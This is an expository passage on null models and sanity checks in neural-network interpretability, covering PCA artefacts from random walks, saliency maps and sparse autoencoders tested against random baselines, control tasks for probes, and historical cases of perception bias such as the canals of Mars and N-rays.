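Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. It uses no template, but it can also create patterns. Researchers often plot their data along the first two or three components and look for a shape.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) applies PCA to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a new random direction. The walk's principal components trace smooth waves even though the steps are random.

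We can see why from the dot products between positions on the walk. The dot product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If every step has length 1, its dot product with itself is 1. If the space also has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two different random steps are almost perpendicular, so their dot product is about 0. The position after three steps is the sum of steps 1 to 3, and the position after five steps is the sum of steps 1 to 5. Only the three steps they share contribute much to their dot product, which is therefore about 3. In general, the dot product of the positions after s and t steps is about the smaller of s and t. This doesn't depend on the directions of the steps, so nearly every walk gives about the same table of dot products.

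PCA looks for lists of scores u₁, u₂, … uₙ, one score for each step, that stay the same apart from their scale when we multiply them by this table. The same lists must also keep their shape under the inverse of the table. Away from the ends of the walk, the inverse replaces each score uₜ with 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁. Cosine waves keep their shape under this operation:

2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t − 1)) − cos(ω(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) × cos(ωt)

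The right-hand side is the original wave multiplied by a constant. PCA also subtracts the walk's average position, which leaves only waves that fit a whole number of half-cycles into the walk, so ω = πk/n for the k-th component. The score on that component after t steps is therefore proportional to cos(πkt/n).

When PCA is applied to a long random walk, the kth principal component has a 6/(π²k²) share of the variance. The first component has 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. An analyst who didn't know this might conclude that the data are nearly one-dimensional, even though the walk moved equally in thousands of dimensions.

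Plotting one wave against another also produces a shape that looks meaningful, a Lissajous curve, which is the kind of looping figure an oscilloscope draws. With θ = πt/n, the first component follows cos θ and the second follows cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the gap between the simulated and predicted waves was mostly narrower than the lines on their graph. The result also holds when steps are more likely in some directions than others, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

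Researchers had used PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training, and had noticed that the first two components held most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these plots with those of a random walk. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and analysed 1,500 steps from the middle of its training. The paths looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component held a larger share of the variance. Because a random walk also produces a curved path, the curve is not evidence of a special route through training. The first component's larger share does suggest that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction.

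Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, found a similar problem in influenza research. Laboratory tests measure how well antibodies against one strain of the virus work against another, and a two-dimensional map of the strains had fitted these measurements well. Moore and Ahmed simulated a virus drifting at random through 100 dimensions and mapped it in the same way, using a method related to PCA. Two dimensions were enough for the simulated virus too, since adding more did not improve the map's predictions.

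To correct this problem in PCA, Moore and Ahmed also proposed fitting the components to the first half of the walk and measuring how much the second half varies along them. The components describe the directions in which the first half happened to wander, and the later steps have no tendency to follow those directions because they are independent of the earlier ones. In a uniform walk through 100 dimensions, this removed most of the first component's apparent dominance. The estimate improved further when they cut the second half into stretches of 25 steps and averaged the results. In another simulation, 14 of the 100 dimensions had 100 times the variance of the others, and the method correctly found 14 strong components.

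The same precaution makes sense for ordered activations, such as those for successive words in a text. Neighbouring activations are often similar, so they can form a path much like a random walk. If the path really follows a particular direction, components fitted to one half of it should also explain much of the variation in the other half.

Comparing the components with something not used to fit them can also help. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict numbers from a few examples. They then ran PCA on the networks' outputs at many points during training. They knew of two formulas that the networks might approximate, one that memorises the training tasks and one that also works on new tasks. They left both formulas out of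 the PCA and plotted them afterwards. The second component tracked the difference between the two formulas, which there would be no particular reason to expect if the component were an artefact of PCA.

### Saliency maps and feature visualisations

Researchers have tested methods for interpreting image networks on random weights since at least 2018. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's classification of an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroyed the network's ability to classify, so a map that explained its classifications should have changed. Maps from some methods did change, but those from guided backpropagation, then a popular method, hardly changed when the upper layers were random, and they still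 outlined the object in the image. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

Feature visualisation, which searches for the image that most activates a unit, has a different weakness. It can produce a clear and striking image that has nothing to do with how the unit responds to normal images. Geirhos and colleagues proved this in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) by adding a small circuit to an image classifier that treated ordinary photographs differently from the artificial images produced by the search. The network classified photographs as accurately as before, but its visualisations showed whatever the researchers wanted, including the Mona Lisa. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit.

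### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer many more chances for this kind of mistake, because one SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, each with a plausible name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

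Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the trained models and on three random versions of them. One was the model before any training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each part of the network. The third was the same as the second, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the network. In a stricter control, they kept the trained weights but gave the network a new random list every time a token appeared, so even two occurrences of "soup" had unrelated lists.

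A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, then tried to use each description to recognise where the latent was active. In the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance, so the descriptions did capture a real connection between the latents and the text, but that connection did not depend on the network having learned anything.

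A likely reason is that language is already sparse before a network processes it. Only a few of the many possible words and topics are present at any point in a text. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few directions, such as x = 2d₁ + 3d₂, where d₁ stands for soup and d₂ for praise. A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = 2(Wd₁) + 3(Wd₂)

The directions change, but there are still two of them, and their amounts are still 2 and 3. An SAE can learn the new directions as easily as the old ones. Real networks also contain steps other than simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such steps could preserve the sparse structure and even seemed to strengthen it. They do not claim to know which effect matters more in full-size models.

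Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random networks, in how many different tokens each latent responded to. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. A latent that responds to "soup" wherever it appears is easy to describe but tells us little about what the network has learned, so a high average score can hide this difference. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks beyond what they find in random ones.

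Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that description scores separated the two when the networks had only one layer. Heap and colleagues saw a similar difference in their smallest Pythia models, where the random versions scored relatively low. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because chess has fewer meaningful features that an SAE can find in the input alone. The word "serendipitous" is a single rare token, but a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the whole position and need not be rare. If so, random networks are a demanding comparison for claims about words but a fairly easy one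 for claims about concepts that a network must compute.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues made the network random and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used activations from trained language models and made part of the SAE random, to find out how much of an SAE's performance depends on the directions it learns.

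An SAE has two parts. The encoder decides which latents are active for a given activation, and how strongly. The decoder holds the dictionary of directions, one for each latent. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** a fixed random projection determines what triggers each latent, while the thresholds and the decoder's directions can change.
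- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. An interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a description of a latent to predict which texts activate it. Probing measures how well the single best latent for a concept, such as positive sentiment, classifies texts, where 0.5 is chance. Editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

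In the headline results, the baselines scored close to the fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The full results for one type of SAE, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B model, are more mixed.

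| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times and tested whether the differences were statistically significant, across two models and several layers. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. If the versions were equal, we would expect about 3 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons to be significant. Full training therefore helps, but the improvement is often small.

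The probing result reflects worst on SAEs. The frozen decoder scored 0.19 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained SAE, so it achieved about 87% of the benefit with directions that were never trained. These directions were not completely arbitrary, since Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the overall spread of the real activations. The size of the dictionary probably explains much of the score. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, enough for some to match a concept well by chance, and the test used whichever one matched best.

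The editing scores need more care because an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Each score averages how often the intended fact changes, which would be 0 for such an edit, and how often the other facts stay the same, which would be 1. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 in that model, so the baselines' similar scores there are weak evidence that they match full training. In Gemma's middle layer, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is also close to the score for doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is well above it, so its tie with full training is meaningful.

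### What the baselines still learn

A defender of SAEs can reply that the baselines are only partly random. They all use activations from a trained model, which contain real structure they can pick up, and each baseline trains the parts that are not frozen.

This matters most for interpretability. A description of a latent is accurate if it predicts when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. In the frozen and soft-frozen decoder baselines, the encoder trains normally, so good descriptions are not very surprising. The frozen encoder baseline is a fairer test because random numbers determine what activates each latent. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some of its latents still had convincing descriptions, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people. A few well-chosen examples are therefore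 weak evidence that an SAE has learned something, but its average score does reflect some learning.

The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A latent's direction, which has length 1, can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, so a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. Training can therefore give a latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions. A similarity of 0.6 may be enough to be useful, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a similarity of 1 with a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵.

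They also tried stricter limits, which partly answers this objection. When every direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting point, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Small adjustments to random directions, together with a trained encoder, are enough to produce most of the performance on these tests.

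### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones, and compared each true feature with the most similar latent.

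In a realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These three types could rebuild the activations fairly well without finding most of the features because 3,200 directions are far more than 100 dimensions require, so many different dictionaries can rebuild the same data about equally well.

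In a simpler version of the experiment, every feature was equally common. The three weaker types of SAE still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. TopK activates the same number of latents for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves TopK fewer ways to rebuild the data with the wrong directions. So an SAE can recover the features, at least in an idealised case, and the type of SAE can make a large difference.

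The implications for language models are less clear. When Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of a TopK SAE and trained it on Gemma's activations, the frozen versions again performed about as well as the fully trained one. They conclude that TopK's advantage comes from the simplified data. But the scores would also be similar if TopK had found many of the true features and the standard measures could not detect this. Deciding between these explanations would require a real model whose features are already known.

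Korznikov and colleagues say that their results count against how researchers evaluate SAEs, not against SAEs themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites the baselines in support of a similar caution, that a feature can have an accurate description even if the network doesn't use it.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that developers of new types of SAE train all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeat the training with several seeds, and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. Absolute scores can be misleading. For example, a probing score of 0.72 is only slightly better than the 0.69 that random directions achieve.

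## Choosing what to compare the pattern with

The sentiment probes on BERT did better than guessing but not clearly better than probes on random networks. Both comparisons are sound, but they test different claims. Doing better than guessing shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, while doing better than the random networks would have been evidence that training put it there. An analyst therefore has to choose a null model that suits the claim and report which one was used.

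### Null models and the questions they answer

A good null model lacks the claimed structure but keeps everything else that might produce the same result. Null models are unusually easy to build for neural networks, because an analyst can copy a network and scramble any part of it. The table lists the main options, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends most of them.

| Null model | What the analyst changes | Question it answers |
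|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Deals the labels out to the examples at random | Could the probe score this well if the labels had nothing to do with the activations? |
| Control task | Gives each distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears | Could the probe have memorised a label for each word? |
| Random weights | Resets every weight | Would any network of this design give the same result on these inputs? |
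| Random blocks | Resets the layers but keeps the trained embeddings | Was the pattern already in the embeddings? |
| Random rotation | Rotates a layer's activations at random | Does the pattern depend on particular units? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Uses a copy of the network saved earlier in training | How much training does the pattern need? |

Probes are often compared with probes trained on shuffled labels. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used this comparison to test probes that separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A probe counted as successful only if its average accuracy was at least 5% higher than that of the shuffled-label probes and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The minimum margin is useful because a tiny difference can be statistically significant when there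 is enough data.

A random rotation keeps the distances and angles between activations but mixes the units together. It is a good test of the claim that one particular unit responds to dogs. If random mixtures of units respond to dogs just as well, that unit is not special. It is a poor test of whether a layer contains information about sentiment, because a probe can use any direction and can still find the sentiment direction after the rotation.

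Checkpoints can show when a pattern appears. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". In the largest Pythia model tested, a probe could tell singular subjects from plural ones almost perfectly by step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance, so neither the wording nor the probe's flexibility explained the result.

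A checkpoint can also be a misleading baseline if training has already produced the pattern by that step. An analyst who compared the finished model with the one at step 512 would find almost no difference and might wrongly conclude that training had not produced the pattern. Efron's random planets had a similar fault because he built increasing gaps into them.

### Control tasks

A probe can do better on real labels than on shuffled ones even if the network does not represent the property being probed. Suppose a probe is trained to label each word's part of speech. After shuffling, "soup" may be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, so nothing the probe learns will help it with new sentences. With the real labels, "soup" is nearly always a noun, so the probe can do much better just by identifying each word and giving its usual tag.

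In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a null model for probes, which they called a control task. They randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags, choosing tags that are common in real text more often, and kept the word's tag the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag, which it can then apply to new sentences. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

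They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. One probe was linear, and others had a hidden layer of their own, which let them learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

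The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real parts of speech, but it was more than 20 points better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much worse at memorising arbitrary tags and barely reduced its accuracy on real parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this did not reliably help.

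*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for bearing little resemblance to natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy is pure memorisation, so a control task may reward a different skill from the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, rather than measuring accuracy alone. This is close to Dennett's test, and it penalises a probe for the effort of memorising a long list of arbitrary tags.

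*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a further problem with control tasks. Instead of training a separate classifier, its method trains a prompt that gets the language model itself to name a word's part of speech. The method scored 74% on the control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one, which made it look like the least selective method in the study, although other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe. The random tags still depend on the identity of the word, and the model's activations contain that information.

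The same idea works for things other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the study therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they were detecting more than position.

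### How many null results to collect

Once an analyst has chosen a null model, the Monte Carlo test turns the comparison into a p-value. The analyst builds B random versions of the null, runs the same analysis on each, and counts how many results are at least as large as the one from the real network. Then

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large) / (B + 1)

The ones count the real network's result along with the B null results. If the real network is no different from the null networks, its result is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 results, so its chance of coming first is 1/(B + 1). Without the ones, an analyst who ran 20 null networks and found that none did as well as the real one would report a p-value of 0, and 20 networks are too few to justify that.

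With B = 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With B = 100, it is 1/101, or 0.0099. If 3 of the 100 null networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or 0.04.

Twenty null networks are therefore just enough for a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not for several tests. An analyst who tests all 12 layers of BERT with a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, in at least one layer, which takes at least 239 null networks however strong the pattern is. Many nulls take little compute, though. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no new network, and resetting the weights requires training only the probe.

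### What training added in three experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks for each. One of these tests was the sentiment experiment. It provides no good evidence that training added sentiment to BERT's activations, but it does not rule that out.

For parts of speech, the paper used probes trained on 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only ones that beat the random networks. They beat those networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. So training added something in the middle layers, but most of what the probes could read was available without it. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

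The last experiment revisited a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The paper ran place names through Pythia-160M and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. It scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe explains. This time the null networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the weights in the layers above them were random.

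The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random results. So the trained layers add to the map, but an analyst who compared them only with guessing would also credit them with the large part already present in the embeddings.

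Here, "from the start" means before the layers are applied, not before training, because training produced the embeddings as well as the layers. This null model separates the contribution of the layers from that of the embeddings, but it doesn't measure how much of the 0.45 is due to training. To measure that, the analyst would need to reset the embeddings too.

The experiment also shows why analysts should report how far a result is from the null networks, along with its p-value. With 100 null networks, a result that narrowly beats them all gets a p-value of 0.0099, and so does one that beats them by 25 standard deviations.

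Comparing a result with random networks can change its interpretation even when nobody is probing for a concept. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) used language models' activations to predict the brain activity of people reading sentences. Models trained on computer code did better than chance, but this doesn't by itself show that code teaches something like human language, because models with random weights did almost as well on one set of sentences. The average correlation between predicted and real brain responses on that set was 0.069 for the code models, 0.064 for the random models, and 0.122 for models trained on simple English stories. Parra calls the random models a "matched reference" and stresses that they are not a chance level, since even an untrained network passes on a lot of information about the sentences.

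Parra had only three random models. All five story-trained models beat all three, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference from the code-trained models was significant, because there were 20 of them.

### When a null is too weak

A null model is too weak if it destroys something ordinary along with the claimed structure. Almost any real data will then beat it.

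In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as the equation for how heat spreads along a rod. They trained SAEs on these networks and looked for latents that followed physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution at each point in space and time. An obvious null is to shuffle the values of the quantity among the points. Every quantity they tried passed this test by more than five standard deviations.

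The test was too easy because physical quantities are smooth: neighbouring points have similar values. Two smooth curves often correlate by accident, for example because both rise from left to right. Shuffling one of them destroys its smoothness, and the correlation almost disappears. With the 4,000 points that Patil and colleagues used for evaluation, shuffled values typically give a correlation of about 1/√4000, or 0.016. Any correlation above 0.08 is therefore more than five standard deviations from zero, even though two unrelated smooth curves could easily reach it.

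Patil and colleagues instead compared against untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, which all produce smooth activations. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these networks' results. Of 25 quantities across six equations, the best latent exceeded the threshold for 13, and a probe on the whole layer exceeded it for 16. Some of the gaps were large. In networks trained on Burgers' equation, which describes a simple kind of shock wave, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, compared with a threshold of 0.07. Because the comparison included networks trained on other equations, these results are evidence that the networks had learned something specific to the equation they were trained on.

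Shuffling can sometimes preserve the smoothness of data. He et al. tested whether six measures of change in a model's output layer really peaked together early in training. They shifted each measure's timeline by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This preserved each measure's rises and falls but removed the alignment between measures. The early peak was statistically significant against this null in three Pythia models (p = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04), but not in OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.12).

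The choice of examples that lack a property can also make a test too easy. In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) tested whether a DNA model could be used to match enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity, with the genes they act on. The model's similarity scores separated true pairs from false ones with an AUROC of up to 0.88. The distance between the enhancer and the gene did the same without a model, because true pairs tend to be close together. When Zhang and colleagues chose false pairs that were as close together as the true ones, both AUROCs fell to chance.

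### A ladder of null models

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much the choice of null can matter across a whole research programme. In the study, an AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on gene activity in single cells. The main model, scGPT, produces a list of activations for each gene. Most of the hypotheses were that the arrangement of these lists reflects biology, for example that a gene's list lies close to those of the genes that regulate it.

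Kendiukhov used a series of null models, which became harder to beat.

| Null model | What the analysis shuffles | What a pattern must show to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | Each entry of the activations, among the genes | The genes have some geometric arrangement |
| Label permutation | Which pairs of genes count as regulatory | The arrangement is related to regulation |
| Rewiring | Links between neighbouring genes, keeping each gene's number of links | It matters which genes are neighbours |
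| Coexpression-matched | Regulatory labels, but only among pairs with similar joint activity and numbers of links | The arrangement reflects more than genes being active together |
| Strictest audit | Nothing new | The pattern beats the 95th percentile of every null at once |

About 40 of the 141 hypotheses gave results in the predicted direction. About 27 beat their first null model, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest audit. If every hypothesis were false and each had a 5% chance of passing one test, we would expect about 7 to pass. So luck is unlikely to explain all 27, especially since many tests required success in several tissues. But about half of the 27 depended on a lenient comparison.

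Even a large effect can fail to beat its null. Testing one hypothesis showed a 0.112 AUROC improvement in detecting regulatory pairs, among the largest effects in the study. The improvement appeared in all six combinations of tissue and data split but exceeded the null in only one. Another hypothesis used a distance based on random walks between neighbouring genes, which outperformed ordinary distance by 0.017. Much of the apparent information about regulation was information about which genes are active together, since the advantage shrank to 0.008 against the coexpression-matched null and was no longer significant in two of three tissues.

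Adding more biological information sometimes weakened the evidence. In Kendiukhov's strongest result, using a database of which genes activate or repress others improved detection by 0.094. Adding more databases raised the improvement to as much as 0.134, but the null models also improved, enough that the result no longer exceeded them in any tissue.

The loops in scGPT's arrangement of genes are harder to judge. The model had significantly more loops than the feature shuffle in 11 of 12 layers in one tissue and in all 12 in the others. It did not have significantly more than the rewired version in any of 24 tests. Kendiukhov concludes that the model creates the loops, but that they depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. Random rewiring also tends to create loops, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the original loops are meaningless.

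### When a null is too strict

Defenders of a pattern can object that comparison with random networks is too strict a test. All of a network's information about a particular input comes from that input. If a review contains the word "awful", a good model will use it, and the word is still useful even though a random network also preserves it. Removing the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found made a model much worse at classifying film reviews. The model would still rely on that direction even if a probe could find sentiment equally well in an untrained copy.

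This objection is right about what the model uses, but it does not support the claim that training put the pattern there. A random network is the proper comparison for that claim. The comparison is too strict only if the analyst concludes that the pattern is absent or unused because the trained network does no better than the random one.

Even for claims about training, comparing a trained network with an untrained one can miss a real difference if both score near the maximum. Patil and colleagues trained a network that solved the heat equation with an error of 0.1%, so it had learned the solution. But the solution was such a simple, smooth curve that probes could read it almost perfectly from every network, including the untrained ones, which left little room for a trained network to score higher. A better test uses a target that a probe cannot easily read from the input or from a random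 network.

Two networks can also reach the same score in different ways. Hewitt and Liang compared the second layer of ELMo with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings.

| Layer and probe | Parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer, linear probe | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo's second layer, linear probe | 96.6% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer, probe with a hidden layer | 97.1% | 1.6 |
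| ELMo's second layer, probe with a hidden layer | 97.0% | 8.8 |

ELMo's second layer probably represents parts of speech more directly than the untrained layer does, even though probes were equally accurate on both. In the control task, probes were worse at memorising words from the second layer, so they must have reached the same accuracy with less help from the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang also cite an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman, in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones when probes had many examples. With fewer examples, the trained networks did much better, since the probes had less chance to memorise.

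An audit that requires a pattern to beat every null at once, like Kendiukhov's, combines several questions into one verdict, so a failure does not show which rival explanation was good enough. A pattern that beats shuffled labels but not random weights may still be present and useful, while one that fails against shuffled labels may not be there at all. Reporting the gap for each null separately, next to the claim it tests, is more informative.

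## Reading the evidence without knowing the expected answer

People see about as many objects in pure noise as in photographs of nature. In *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026) showed each of 81 adults three nature photographs and one image of random light and dark dots, for five minutes each. The participants drew and named everything they could see, except what the photographs actually showed. They reported a median of nine objects per image, with no significant difference between noise and nature. Nearly 40% of the objects were animals.

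The instructions were to "let your imagination run free", so the participants may not have believed in what they drew. But an analyst naming a latent has a similar instruction, because the task assumes there is something to name. A null model can show that a pattern is stronger than chance, but someone still has to look at the pattern and decide what it is. Blinding protects that step by ensuring that whoever reads the evidence doesn't know which answer the researchers expect, or which items are real and which are controls.

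### The canals of Mars

From 1877, the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew Mars with a network of fine straight lines, which became known as canals. Other astronomers could not see them. In 1903, J. E. Evans and E. Walter Maunder published an experiment on whether "entirely unbiassed observers" would see such lines where none existed (quoted from the opening reprinted in ASOD's *Modified Test Drawing of Mars*). They had classes of about twenty boys from a Greenwich school, most of them 12 to 14 years old, copy a round picture three to six inches across. Each boy sat at a measured distance from the picture.

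One picture followed Schiaparelli's 1890 drawing, but Evans and Maunder replaced his canals with small irregular markings put in "at haphazard", according to the original caption in ELTE's *Maunder's test map of Mars (1903)*. Some of the boys who copied it drew straight lines anyway. RH (2009) reproduces six of the copies, made at various distances.

The boys had no theory about Mars to defend, so expectation cannot be the whole explanation. From far enough away, the eye apparently joins small marks that it cannot separate, so blinding did not stop the boys from making the mistake. Evans and Maunder could recognise the mistake because they knew what was on the disc. Their experiment showed that drawings of canals were weak evidence for canals, since people could draw them when none were there. It could not show that Mars had no canals, but photographs from spacecraft later did.

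### A missing prism

The French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, in 1903. He detected it by eye in a dark room, as a slight brightening of a faint light. The Skeptic's *From the archive* recounts that French teams soon reported that N-rays passed through wood and aluminium but not water, and came from living and dead bodies. Many leading physicists outside France could not detect them.

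The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904, where Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. According to APS's *September 1904*, Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark and asked Blondlot to repeat the observation, and Blondlot reported the same pattern as before.

The readings did not depend on the prism, so they could not be measurements of a spectrum it had produced. This seriously weakened Blondlot's evidence, but one test with a missing prism could not rule out every kind of N-ray. Other laboratories' failures to detect N-rays were stronger evidence against them. A longer test would also have shown how likely an observer was to get the same score by guessing. For example, an assistant could toss a coin before each of 20 readings, remove the prism on heads, and ask the observer whether it was there. An observer who was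 guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

Blondlot's side also had photographs of the effect, but an operator's expectations can bias even what an instrument records. In a letter to *Nature*, reproduced in Kook Science's *N ray*, Wood pointed out that the experimenter moved the photographic plate by hand and knew about each change of conditions. He could have held it a fraction of a second longer on one side without realising it.

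### Why the strongest examples invite a story

When analysts name a unit or a latent from the texts that activate it most, selection alone gives those texts something in common. The analysts also don't see texts that fit the emerging explanation but leave the unit inactive, or texts that activate it weakly for some other reason. Leavitt and Morcos add that striking examples tempt people to assume that the unit handles a clearly defined part of the network's task, which no list of examples can show.

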